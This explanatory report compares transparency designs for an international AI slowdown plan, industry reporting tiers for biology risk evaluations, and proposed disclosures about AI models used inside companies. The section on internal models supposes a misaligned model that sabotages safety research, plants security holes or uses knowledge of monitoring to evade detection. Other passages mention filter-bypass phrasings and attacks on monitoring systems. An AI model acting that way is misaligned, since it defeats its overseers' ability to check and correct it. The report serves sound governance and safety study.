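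AI 2040 favors continuing research because it expects a long ban to break down. A ban would also make a covert project more valuable to whoever ran it. In the forum discussion of AI Futures Project's plan, one of the authors imagined negotiations over restarting research dragging on into 2040, by which time a hidden project with 100,000 chips has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times as efficient. Under the main plan such a project would be far behind the legal ones, but under a ban it might be ahead of everyone.

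The reader he was answering wanted to go further and destroy the chip factories, along with the machines needed to build new ones. That reader estimated that rebuilding the supply chain would take 10 to 20 years, which would make a broken treaty much less of an emergency, and that spies would have an over 70% chance of discovering a covert project. The author replied that this might be as good as the main plan or better. Another reader of AI Futures Project's post objected that Plan S as written lets chip production keep growing slowly. If the ban ended after a few decades, the world would have far more computing power than when the ban began, and AI could advance much faster than if there had been no ban.

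| Design | What leaves the research site | Whom outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Finished models, and almost all research on request | Monitors who check that the logs are complete |
| Filtered transparency | Finished models, redacted reports, researchers | Auditors, and whoever redacts their reports |
| Algorithmic security | Finished models | Auditors whom nobody outside can question |
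| Ban on large-scale research | Nothing new | Inspectors who look for hidden chips |

### How much would leak

Kokotajlo and his co-authors guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. They call the figures very rough, say they are not security experts, and invite experts to make their own forecasts.

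The figures depend on what algorithmic progress consists of. A new architecture or a better optimisation method is easy to pass on. Other progress comes from large datasets and libraries of training exercises, software designed for particular hardware, and methods that work only with vast computing power. A covert project would struggle to copy or use these even if it knew about them, which helps to explain why a third of progress would not leak even if companies published almost everything. Some of the data would also be in the database that no human may view, and the cap on outgoing data would slow the transfer of large files.

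Under filtered transparency, information would leak mainly through people. AI 2040 expects that researchers who regularly came and went would almost certainly report most of the algorithms to their governments. The estimates imply that 70% of what would leak under full publication would still leak (47 divided by 67). Algorithmic security would cut this to about 21%.

Letting researchers go home adds 33 percentage points, and publishing everything as well adds only 20 more. A government unwilling to confine its researchers would already have lost most of the secrecy it hoped to keep, and redacting the reports would preserve relatively little. If the numbers are roughly right, this is a strong argument against filtered transparency, since the public would lose much of the evidence for a modest gain in security.

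The conclusion is sensitive to the middle number, though. If the share under filtered transparency were 30% instead of 47%, publication would add 37 points and going home only 16. Employees of today's companies go home every night, and some of what they know stays secret for months or years, so 30% doesn't seem absurd. But today's companies don't have Chinese auditors inside them, which is a reason to expect a higher share.

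The percentages also leave out timing. Under total transparency, an algorithm leaks the day someone writes it down. Under filtered transparency, it might not leak until a researcher next travels home, and a government might then need more time to make sense of an incomplete account. A year's delay could matter a great deal in a fast-moving field. AI 2040 asks for forecasts that include how quickly algorithms would leak.

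Who receives the leaks also matters. The researchers would mostly be reporting to the American and Chinese governments, which are the most likely to run a large covert project. Full publication might add little to what those two governments know. But for a third country, or a group that had obtained an existing model, learning a method could depend almost entirely on its being published.

AI 2040 imagines a covert Chinese project with computing power equal to 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The whole world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of that goes to AI research. Suppose better algorithms let the legal projects do 100 times as much with each chip, and 67% of that progress leaks. If the 67% applies to the logarithm of the improvement, the covert project improves by a factor of 100 to the power 0.67, or about 22, so its chips do the work of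 11 million at the old efficiency.

| Design | Share leaked | Covert project's effective chips after a 10-fold improvement | After a 100-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 2.3 million | 11 million |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1.5 million | 4.4 million |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.7 million | 1 million |

The covert project never comes close to the legal ones, which start with 200 times as many chips and get all of the algorithmic improvement. This agrees with Rodriguez and Cox, who report that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace. But if AI becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, a covert project only has to reach that level, and every leaked algorithm brings it closer. The choice between designs matters more as the legal projects' algorithms improve. After a 10-fold improvement, full publication gives the covert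 project about 1.6 times as much effective computing power as filtered transparency does, and after a 100-fold improvement about 2.5 times.

AI 2040's policy of relying on more chips instead of better algorithms would therefore limit the damage under any of the designs, but total transparency depends on it most.

### The case for openness, and an older case against it

AI 2040 chooses total transparency, although it accepts that openness helps covert projects because more algorithms leak. It considers bad regulation the greater danger, and argues that secrecy makes regulation worse because fewer people can examine the evidence. The critics mostly accept that leaks help covert projects, but disagree about how much that matters and whether openness would improve regulation.

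Bostrom weighed openness earlier, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He considered several kinds separately, including openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term. In the long term, he thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably still good, but he worried about openness in source code, science and possibly capabilities.

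He worried more about competition than about hidden projects. If everyone can copy the leader's methods, the leader will have only a small lead when advanced AI arrives. It may then lose the race if it uses any safety method that causes a delay or makes its AI perform worse. For example, a company with a two-week lead probably can't spend six months on tests, though it could with a two-year lead.

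AI 2040 avoids this problem by having governments slow everyone down together, so that no company needs a lead to be careful. Bostrom's worry would return if the deal collapsed. One reader of the scenario thought that dozens of companies around the world would then be able to create superintelligence, whereas before the deal only one might have. Under algorithmic security, a collapse would probably leave the projects further apart, although anyone who left a sealed site would suddenly be worth a lot of money to the other projects.

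Bostrom's categories also suggest sorting information by content. A government could publish safety tests and the goals that companies train into their models, while keeping new architectures secret. Filtered transparency could work like this if the two sides agreed to it. But safety cases often depend on the architecture. For example, people need to know how a model reasons to judge an argument that monitoring will catch its bad behaviour.

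### Critics who want AI ideas restricted

Some critics think all of these designs let too many ideas circulate. A reader in the forum discussion of AI Futures Project's plan argued that researchers who can communicate freely will probably discover and publish an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. Inspecting enormous datacentres would then no longer help. The reader quoted Steven Byrnes, an independent AI safety researcher, who thinks progress depends mainly on people experimenting with small models and sharing the results. Byrnes expects that once they find the right approach, tens of thousands of actors will be able to train a superintelligence.

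The reader wanted the reverse of total transparency. Only researchers with a security clearance would learn about advanced methods, and passing them on would be a serious crime. Chinese officials and researchers would always be present in American labs, and their American counterparts in Chinese labs. The reader cited two precedents: the US government's long-standing limits on what experts may publish about military radar, and its even stricter controls on nuclear weapons knowledge.

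Another participant asked what would happen when the vetted researchers found the efficient algorithm. Both governments would know about it, and either could run it secretly without many chips. The reader conceded the danger, and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95% even if only Washington and Beijing had the algorithm. On this view, secrecy helps because it gives more time in which someone might come up with a better idea.

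One of AI 2040's authors replied that limits on speech are generally bad for the usual reasons and would make the public worse at judging risks and safety cases. The author would be open to stricter rules, however, if there were political support and a way to reduce the harm. Another reader doubted that a small lab would make such a discovery, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that figure is right, a covert project would benefit much less from leaked algorithms than the table above implies.

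The objection is valid, since none of the designs, except perhaps the ban, would do much against an algorithm that runs on ordinary hardware. But algorithmic security wouldn't fix this, because it controls what leaves a few guarded sites, and the algorithm could come from a university with a modest cluster. To stop that, governments would have to control what researchers everywhere say to each other. The comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly reassuring, because a state that learns how to build a bomb still needs rare materials, while the feared algorithm would need only common chips.

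Such controls would also face strong opposition. Ramez Naam, whom thezvi quotes, thinks that AI 2040's existing restrictions already violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and prohibit unreasonable searches. Making it a crime to discuss an algorithm would be much harder to reconcile with the First Amendment than limiting chips.

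### Would public evidence improve the rules?

The blogger 1a3orn likes the idea of people outside AI companies understanding how AI is trained, but is somewhat unsure how AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's plan, would do it. In a critique, 1a3orn objects that the plan explains how governments would find out about a dangerous practice but hardly explains how they would decide what to do. When a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning in the scenario, the American president calls Xi Jinping, and the two bargain, threaten and yell until they agree on a ban. In general, countries in the scenario ban a practice if most of them consider it unsafe, with more weight given to those with more bargaining power.

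International agreements usually limit this kind of bargaining. 1a3orn gives the example of the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are supposed to produce different results than power alone would. The lack of such a procedure is a serious problem for the claim that openness leads to better rules. If the outcome depends on which president can threaten more, better evidence may change what they argue about but not who wins.

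This matters more because each country could destroy the other's new datacentres. 1a3orn compares this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar shows clearly whether missiles are in the air. With AI, the signal would come from experts who are notorious for disagreeing. Total transparency would let many more experts join in, which might expose mistakes but would also let each government choose which credible experts to cite. Auditors in a closed site might agree sooner, but with less chance of anyone catching an error they all shared.

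An AI 2040 author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author also thought that openness with case-by-case bargaining would still be a significant improvement on the present. That is probably true, but there is no deal at present, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer total transparency to filtered transparency with a proper procedure for settling disputes.

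Some practical evidence supports the claim that secrecy leads to worse judgements. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that for months only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss everything that companies had provided for its report on AI risk. Once the redactions were finished and the group could talk to more of their peers, "a whole host of new considerations and framings" came up. This was one project, and the new ideas came from specialists, not the general public, so a wider group of cleared experts might have had the same ideas.

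Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, also objects to openness on commercial grounds, arguing that forced publication would weaken property rights and discourage companies from making the remaining discoveries. He also thinks the public would gain less than AI 2040 suggests, because algorithms have become less important relative to computing power since about 2018. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accepts that publication would weaken the incentive to develop algorithms, but calls this "a feature, not a bug", since nobody can undo a discovery or easily keep it from covert projects. If Krier is right that algorithms matter less, publishing them would also help covert projects less.

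Krier finds it misleading to call the plan close to mandatory open source when it would ban releasing advanced model weights. The reply is that people value open-source software because they can inspect it, and that training code and data are easier to inspect than weights, which are "an uninterpretable pile of numbers". Weights are also easier to abuse, because a criminal who has a finished model can cheaply remove its refusals, while one who has only the code must pay to train the whole model.

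Some readers of the exchange disagreed about what helps an auditor most. One would rather have the weights than the code and data, because researchers already have a reasonable number of techniques that need only the weights. Another thought weights would become more important as companies spend more of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour and can have effects that are hard to predict from the training material. An author then admitted that the original reply was somewhat misleading, because most of the training data would be in the opaque database, where only AI systems could examine it.

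Outsiders could still run experiments on the weights without viewing them, which answers part of the criticism. This access may matter more for good regulation than the published algorithms do. A government could offer similar access under filtered transparency by letting outsiders submit experiments and having auditors check the results before release.

### Which danger is greater

AI 2040 relies on judgement rather than calculation for its claim that bad regulation is more dangerous than covert projects. A calculation would need to estimate how likely a covert project is, how much the extra leaks would speed it up, and how often regulators would approve something disastrous under secrecy but reject it if the public had seen the evidence. Showing that regulators make mistakes isn't enough, since publication only helps when it changes what they do. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo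 puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if Plan A goes ahead, but that figure covers every cause.

Two forum readers disagreed about how likely a covert project is. One thought that if the United States and China were frightened enough to sign such a deal, neither would want to cheat. The other answered that each would still gain power by having a slightly better AI than its rival, so fear would lead them to agree on a lower limit and then cheat on that. Algorithmic security looks better if cheating is likely, but the cheating government would have its own people inside the sealed site and might get the algorithms from them.

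1a3orn is also unsure whether China would want the deal. China leads in batteries, industrial robots, power plants and many other technologies, and is perhaps eight months behind in AI. Its leaders may not believe that eight months will decide the future. An author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to sign. thezvi reports a related disagreement. One commentator thinks China would accept equality in AI but never a permanent American lead, while another expects the United States to insist on keeping its lead. Total transparency would make equality much easier to enforce, which might persuade China to accept the deal but lead the United States to reject it. Filtered transparency would also give away a large part of the American lead, according to the leak estimates.

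1a3orn and Krier both think AI 2040 underestimates the danger that governments will abuse the inspection system. The plan caps worldwide AI use with zero data retention at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, use that is private only some of the time at 100 million, and use with no such privacy at 100 billion. If use reached all three caps, about one chip in a million would offer full privacy. 1a3orn argues that when nearly every business and political campaign relies on AI, access to the records of its use would amount to surveillance of almost everything. Krier adds that the inspections are meant to catch countries breaking the deal, not officials misusing it.

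AI 2040's authors answer that the US government can already see into datacentres if it wants to, and that the new monitors would let the public and foreign governments see the same things. One reader objected that using those powers today uses up political capital and that the government might lose in court. One author also told 1a3orn that the plan would still work with far more private use and without the ban on releasing weights. Those changes would remove much of the objection but make misuse harder to detect.

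Filtered transparency and algorithmic security would require the same inspections, so the danger of surveillance doesn't count against openness in particular. If anything, it counts against the closed designs, because they give governments the monitors without giving the public the research records. An AI 2040 author told a sceptical reader that total research transparency is "NOT a load bearing part of Plan A" and that filtered transparency would also fit the plan. That may be true of the slowdown itself, but AI 2040's best answer to Krier is that the public could watch the regulators, and under filtered transparency the public would rely on reports that those regulators had helped to redact.

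## The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers for biology evaluations

AI companies already decide which parts of a sensitive report to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) gives them shared guidelines for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Forum is an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it says the guidelines reflect preliminary thinking across those firms.

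Companies test for this danger in three main ways: benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions; red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model; and uplift studies, which compare people who use the model with people who don't. Publishing the details of a test lets other researchers judge and repeat it. But the details may also be an information hazard, or may simply draw attention to a way of doing harm, which the Forum calls an attention hazard.

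### The three tiers

Tier 1 is for the public. Tier 2 is for "trusted networks", which may include government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators. Tier 3 is for those responsible for guarding against the risk, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency. Under the Frontier Model Forum's precautionary rule, a company should share information with a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this won't create an information or attention hazard. The Forum doesn't define high confidence or specify who must have it.

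Suppose a company wants to know whether its model helps beginners with laboratory work. It gives 40 biology students a harmless problem, a yeast culture that won't grow. Half may use the model, and the other half may use only a search engine. Sixty percent of the students with the model find the fault, compared with 40% of the others. The company also asks the model 120 of its own questions, and while doing so its staff discover a phrasing that gets past the model's biology filter.

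| Part of the report | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Research question: does the model help beginners fix failed experiments? | Public |
| Participants: 40 students, their training and their experience with AI | Public |
| Score: 60% with the model, 40% without | Public, unless the result is itself hazardous |
| One sample question | Public, without any hazardous details |
| Threat model: who might misuse this skill, and how | Trusted networks; mostly private if the possible harm is very great |
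| Full study design, and how staff strengthened the model | Trusted networks |
| The phrasing that gets past the filter | Private, at least at first |
| The 120 questions | Private |

A member of the public could learn that the model helped, but might not be able to tell whether fixing a yeast culture has much to do with making a weapon, which depends on the threat model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard five months later that would make more of the threat model public. Each company would state what kind of attacker it has in mind, what that attacker might attempt and which AI abilities would help. The paper's example attacker is a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. Such a summary explains why a test matters without giving the full threat model that the Forum wants to protect.

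The Forum would publish the methods and results of public benchmarks in full, but would share the detailed methods of uplift studies only within trusted networks or keep them private. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks were the only tests in companies' model reports whose results a reader could clearly interpret. Benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. An uplift study can resemble real misuse more closely than a benchmark does, so the public may know least about some of the most relevant evidence.

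### When the result decides the tier

The scheme lists 18 kinds of information and marks eight as results-dependent, so their tier may change with the test's results. The eight include the models tested, the sample tasks and the main findings. Footnotes allow similar discretion over the exact branch of biology and the description of the participants. In the yeast study, the company would publish an unremarkable score. If the test had confirmed a new biological threat, the company might withhold the finding and even the name of the model.

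The Frontier Model Forum gives inconsistent advice about naming models. It recommends naming a model that is already publicly available, even if this increases the hazard, because outside security experts could then help fix the problem. But it also advises against publishing that a particular model has an exploitable weakness if the weakness could significantly increase biological risk. A company that finds such a weakness in a publicly available model could use this advice to justify either naming the model or not naming it.

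The phrasing that got past the filter could go to a wider audience once the company had fixed the problem, or after a set period (the Forum's example is 12 months). Before then, the company could warn trusted networks that the weakness exists without naming the model or the method. Because either condition is enough, details of a flaw could spread before anyone had fixed it. The risk is greater for models with freely downloadable weights, because the developer can't repair copies that people already have. The time limit also puts little pressure on a slow company, since it allows wider sharing but doesn't require it.

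Some experts consulted by the Forum wanted more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, especially if the claim supports a safety case. They argued that a detailed report would reveal little to an attacker if the ability is absent, and that outsiders need the details to check the claim. The first reason holds only if the claim is true. If the evaluators missed the ability, a detailed report could show someone else where to look. The second reason is stronger, since a model can fail a test because the evaluators didn't try hard enough to elicit the ability.

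### Publishing how evaluators strengthened the model

Evaluators often try to bring out the most a model can do, which they call elicitation. They may train it further on biology, give it search tools or let it attempt each question several times. A reader can't interpret a low score without knowing how much of this they did, but a full account could teach someone how to make the model more dangerous.

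The Frontier Model Forum put these methods in Tier 2. It acknowledged that many experts wanted them public but said there wasn't enough consensus. As a compromise, it suggested publishing the hours of work involved or general principles, such as the use of tools. McCaslin and colleagues ask for much more. For full credit under their standard, a company would have to describe any data it used for extra training, how it designed the prompts, and its limits on time and tokens. It could leave out sensitive details if it gave them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and published that body's statement about them.

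Outsiders can learn a lot from some of the less sensitive details. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the reviewers examined Anthropic's public evidence on whether that model could replace the rare experts needed to create a new chemical or biological weapon. In one test, which involved designing RNA sequences, people had up to two or three hours. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a researcher's time at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the people had two to ten times the resources, and worried that the test had understated the model's ability. (On those prices alone the gap would be 6 to 15 times, though the model also had a specialised chip.)

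The reviewers could raise this objection only because Anthropic had published the budget. Knowing the number of tokens would hardly help an attacker, so there is little reason to keep such figures from the public. A dataset for making a model better at dangerous biology is far more sensitive, so the independent statement seems a better solution there.

### What readers can infer from silence

Under these guidelines, a company may publish a reassuring result in detail and withhold most of an alarming one. This biases the published reports toward reassuring results, so a missing report is some evidence of an alarming one.

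Suppose companies run 1,000 evaluations and 100 have alarming results. They publish 20 of the alarming ones and 810 of the 900 reassuring ones, leaving out the other 90 for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time. Someone who reads all 830 published reports finds alarming results in 2.4% of them, although the true share is 10%. Of the 170 unpublished evaluations, 80 had alarming results, so a person who knows that an evaluation took place but sees no report should raise their estimate of the chance that its results were alarming from 10% to 47%.

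The numbers are invented, but the effect occurs whenever companies withhold alarming results more often than reassuring ones. Secrecy may also mislead casual readers more than attackers, because attackers have a reason to look for gaps and casual readers probably won't notice them. Gaps are easiest to spot when reports follow a standard format. If a company always names the model it tested and one day doesn't, an attacker may guess which model to try. Bostrom similarly warned that clumsy concealment can alert an adversary.

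A company could hide the clue by withholding some reassuring results at random, but the public would lose good evidence. The company would do better to commit to publishing the same few items whatever the result. For a model that crosses a danger threshold, the Frontier Model Forum suggests researchers may share only high-level information, such as the overall risk level. If companies always did at least this, an attacker would learn that a model was dangerous but not how to exploit it, and everyone else would get the warning too.

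A company can also be selective within a report. McCaslin and colleagues warn that it might report only scores from a model with its safeguards switched on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. Under their standard, a report should state which safeguards were active and whether the evaluators decided, before running the test, what score would be worrying. Evaluators who had to disclose whether they had decided this in advance would find it harder to explain away a bad result.

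### Who belongs to the trusted network

The guidelines don't explain who decides whether a researcher or vendor is trusted, or what someone can do if a company turns them away. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing started with a much smaller group than Tier 2 describes. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published ten days after the tiers, describes an exchange restricted to member firms. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, describes plans for a trial with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and for more channels to governments as needed.

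Academics and public-interest groups can't realistically join the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Membership* requires that a firm can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has safety reviews that can delay a release, and supports the Forum financially for at least three years. According to *Our mission*, members' representatives sit on the Forum's board and members' fees fund it. The companies that produce the sensitive results therefore also control who receives them through the Forum.

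It makes sense to start with a small group, because members have staff who can fix a weakness quickly and each new recipient of information about that weakness could leak it. The companies also needed legal arrangements to share information without breaking competition law. But these reasons don't justify permanently excluding independent biosecurity researchers, especially when a rival company can be a more dangerous recipient than a university laboratory.

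The guidelines also provide no check on how a company sorts its own report. In *AI-Bio Workstream*, the Frontier Model Forum promises that specialists will carefully review its own biology material before publication, but this doesn't cover its members' reports. Commercial secrecy makes the sorting harder to judge, because Tier 2 includes methods that are merely proprietary and Tier 3 includes even harmless private datasets. When Anthropic published a redacted version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), it gave similarly mixed reasons: proprietary information, details that could help attackers, and unfinished analysis. Readers can't tell from such a general statement why a particular passage is missing, though an independent reviewer with both versions could.

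### Incidents and near misses

Someone may also discover a dangerous weakness in a model after its release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for keeping the three activities in its title separate. Suppose a user gets past a biology filter, but the company's monitoring stops the conversation before the model gives any dangerous help. The company would close the gap, which is incident response, and could voluntarily warn other developers, which is information sharing. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body, usually because a law or agreement requires it. The Forum would reserve it for events that meet defined criteria, and thinks voluntary channels are generally better for near misses.

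The voluntary agreement covers information about weaknesses in models, threats of unauthorised access or manipulation, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use it for nine safety and security purposes, such as improving evaluations or safeguards, but informing the public is not one of them. Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and better safety procedures. The Frontier Model Forum reports that this has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gives too little detail for outsiders to check the claim.

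The Forum worries that broad reporting rules would overwhelm regulators with minor cases. It also expects companies to share less if warning a competitor could create a legal duty to report. Both concerns are reasonable, but a series of near misses may be the best early evidence that a safeguard is failing. Under this arrangement, six companies could learn from one another that the same kind of filter kept failing, while no government knew. Regular counts of near misses, without technical details, would let a regulator notice the pattern without burdening the companies much. The Forum also wants the companies that must report to help define what counts as an incident. They know the systems best, but they have an interest in a narrow definition.

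A company can choose to publish such cases itself. According to WDBO, Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report described attempts by unnamed users to do research that could have led to biological weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* called the 154-page document the industry's first known admission of this kind.

### Do companies follow the tiers?

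Recent reports by OpenAI and Anthropic broadly follow the tiers on methods and datasets, but they disclose more about alarming results than the guidelines require. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names its biology tests and gives the scores, the thresholds and, for the tests of laboratory skill, the expert scores used for comparison. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests of whether it could help novices, so OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The guidelines would have allowed OpenAI to publish little more than that rating.

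OpenAI kept several datasets private, in line with Tier 3. It described its elicitation only in outline, mentioning "scaffolding and prompting where relevant". This fits the Forum's compromise but gives much less detail than McCaslin and colleagues want. The biology section describes the questions but doesn't include a sample, although the Forum recommends one for each benchmark.

Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the threshold of 80%. But it had refused many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as successes. OpenAI published both figures. A reader who saw only the first would have thought the model had stayed below the threshold.

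OpenAI also included worrying findings by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. SecureBio tested a version of Astra without the usual refusals on evading biological screening. One answer earned full marks, the first SecureBio had seen do so, though its experts weren't sure the answer would work in practice. OpenAI published the finding but not the answer, as the tiers recommend.

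Anthropic has also published alarming conclusions. In June 2026 it wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it judged the model below its threshold for novel weapons. In September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

This verdict is that the model lacks an ability, and some of the Forum's experts wanted more openness about claims of that kind. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model was probably below the threshold, but notes that the evidence depended heavily on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. It also expresses high concern that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of this risk, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess other risks.

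The verdict also depends on where the company sets the threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic changed its threshold from AI that could "significantly help" people seeking to make novel weapons to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. It concluded that its models may provide significant help but don't meet the new test. The new wording may describe the danger better, but when a company sets its own threshold, a change of wording can turn an alarming result into a reassuring one, and the Forum's guidelines treat alarming and reassuring results very differently. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but had not done so.

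The Forum called its scheme preliminary and recommended updating it regularly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists eight later issue briefs, the most recent from July 2026, but no revision of the tiers.

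## Proposals for reporting on AI models used inside companies

A company usually publishes a system card when it releases a model, so a model that only its own staff use may not have one. Such a model can be much more capable than any model on sale. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues give the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic's staff had it for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

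Companies may never release some of their models. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) pointed out that a company whose model speeds up its research has little reason to sell the same help to competitors. At the time, Google already had a coding assistant that only its employees could use, and OpenAI was waiting months to release a model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition.

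Companies increasingly use these models to build the next ones. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that some observers expect this to end in fully automated research. AISI is uncertain how far and how fast automation will go, but warns that it could outpace efforts to measure models' capabilities and test safeguards.

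A mistake by an internal model can also do a different kind of damage, because a model that works for the research team may work every day on the code that trains its successor, which a customer's chatbot can't edit. If the internal model were misaligned, or a spy had tampered with it, it could distort safety research, leave security holes in code or spoil the training data of later models. Outsiders can at least test a public model for such tendencies.

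### Which models count as internal

Internal deployment is usually defined by who can use a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Jacob Charnock and three co-authors at MATS Research, an AI safety research programme, defines it by what the model is used for. Under this definition, a model is internally deployed if a company uses it for "privileged" tasks, which materially shape the company's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. The paper counts AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure as privileged tasks.

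The difference between the two definitions matters most when a model goes on sale. Under the usual definition, the model is then no longer an internal deployment, even if it still writes the company's training code. The other definition still covers it, because the risk comes from what the model does inside the company.

The newer definition also has a gap. If staff used an unreleased model only to look for security holes in other companies' software, that might not count as a privileged task, even though the model would be very valuable to a thief. Charnock and colleagues would study the special risks of unreleased models separately. They also think companies will very likely use such models for privileged tasks, which would bring the models under the reporting rules anyway.

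### Fifteen questions for a company

Charnock and colleagues sort their proposed disclosures into four categories.

| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How are internal models related to the public ones? How do they score on a few benchmarks relevant to automating AI research? What share of internal inference (running models for the company's own purposes) do they account for? Where are they well ahead of public models? |
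| Usage | What tasks do they do? Do they usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards are in place? How has the company tried to defeat them? How do the models score on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor them? |
| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? What rules and reporting channels do employees have? Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how would it respond? How does it review its practices? Who can use the models? |

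A rival could use a company's answers about capabilities to work out where the company is putting its resources, or to learn long before a release that a large training run has begun. For information about a model's family, the proposal is to tell auditors and regulators first, for example, that an internal model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, and to tell everyone else a little later. For computing power, the company would publish normalised figures or a broad summary, and give the details to a regulator or to a third party bound by a confidentiality agreement.

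Benchmark scores are mainly a burden to report. The two suggested tests are RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, which sets long software tasks. Both are hard to run reliably, and the best models may be getting too close to full marks for their scores to be informative. Charnock and colleagues would ask for scores only after a major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

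Answers about usage could reveal how a company organises its research or give competitors new ideas. The public would therefore get a general description, while trusted third parties would get details of particular pipelines and the models' autonomy. Companies already publish a little about their internal use. OpenAI, for example, has disclosed that its researchers used its Codex coding tool to monitor and debug the training run for a Codex release. But a public summary could leave out how autonomously the models work, which is what makes internal use risky. A phrase such as "coding assistance" covers both a program that finishes an engineer's line of code and an agent that rewrites training code overnight.

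The proposal divides safety mitigations into alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch violations by a user or the model itself. A company can usually describe how it trains a model to be honest without helping attackers. But if it described exactly how its monitoring worked, an attacker or a misaligned model could use the description to avoid detection. Trusted parties would therefore get detailed accounts of safeguards through encrypted channels, and the public would get redacted versions. Sharing the details can reveal weaknesses. For example, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new ones.

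A company's answers about governance can embarrass it if its procedures are poor. They can also give a careless competitor an excuse if they reveal even weaker rules than its own. The remedy is again to publish a summary and report sensitive matters confidentially. Some specific facts seem safe to publish and are useful. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's alignment before using it widely inside the company, so outsiders can ask whether that was long enough.

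These remedies protect a company's trade secrets and reputation better than they protect it from its regulator. Confidentiality can't prevent the regulator from finding a practice inadequate, as Charnock and colleagues concede, and presumably it shouldn't. The remedies also let companies decide which answers to make public until the risks are clearer.

### Four priorities and a 90-day limit

Companies that find fifteen questions too many could start with four, which Charnock and colleagues chose for offering significant benefit at little cost or risk:

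- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and what does it plan to do if it sees any?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safety mitigations are in place for the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and by what methods?

The reporting burden is low partly because companies already disclose similar information or have promised to. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies, for example, already cover internal models that are more advanced than their public ones. The list would therefore add less than the harder questions would. Only the last item requires a number, and a company could answer the other three with careful wording that would be hard to disprove. The list leaves out how long models work without human steering and how much computing power they use.

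Under the proposal, companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. Fixed dates are easy to enforce, while reports prompted by a change are more informative but rely on the company to notice and admit the change. It makes sense to have both, because a six-week internal period like that of Mythos Preview could fit entirely between two quarterly reports.

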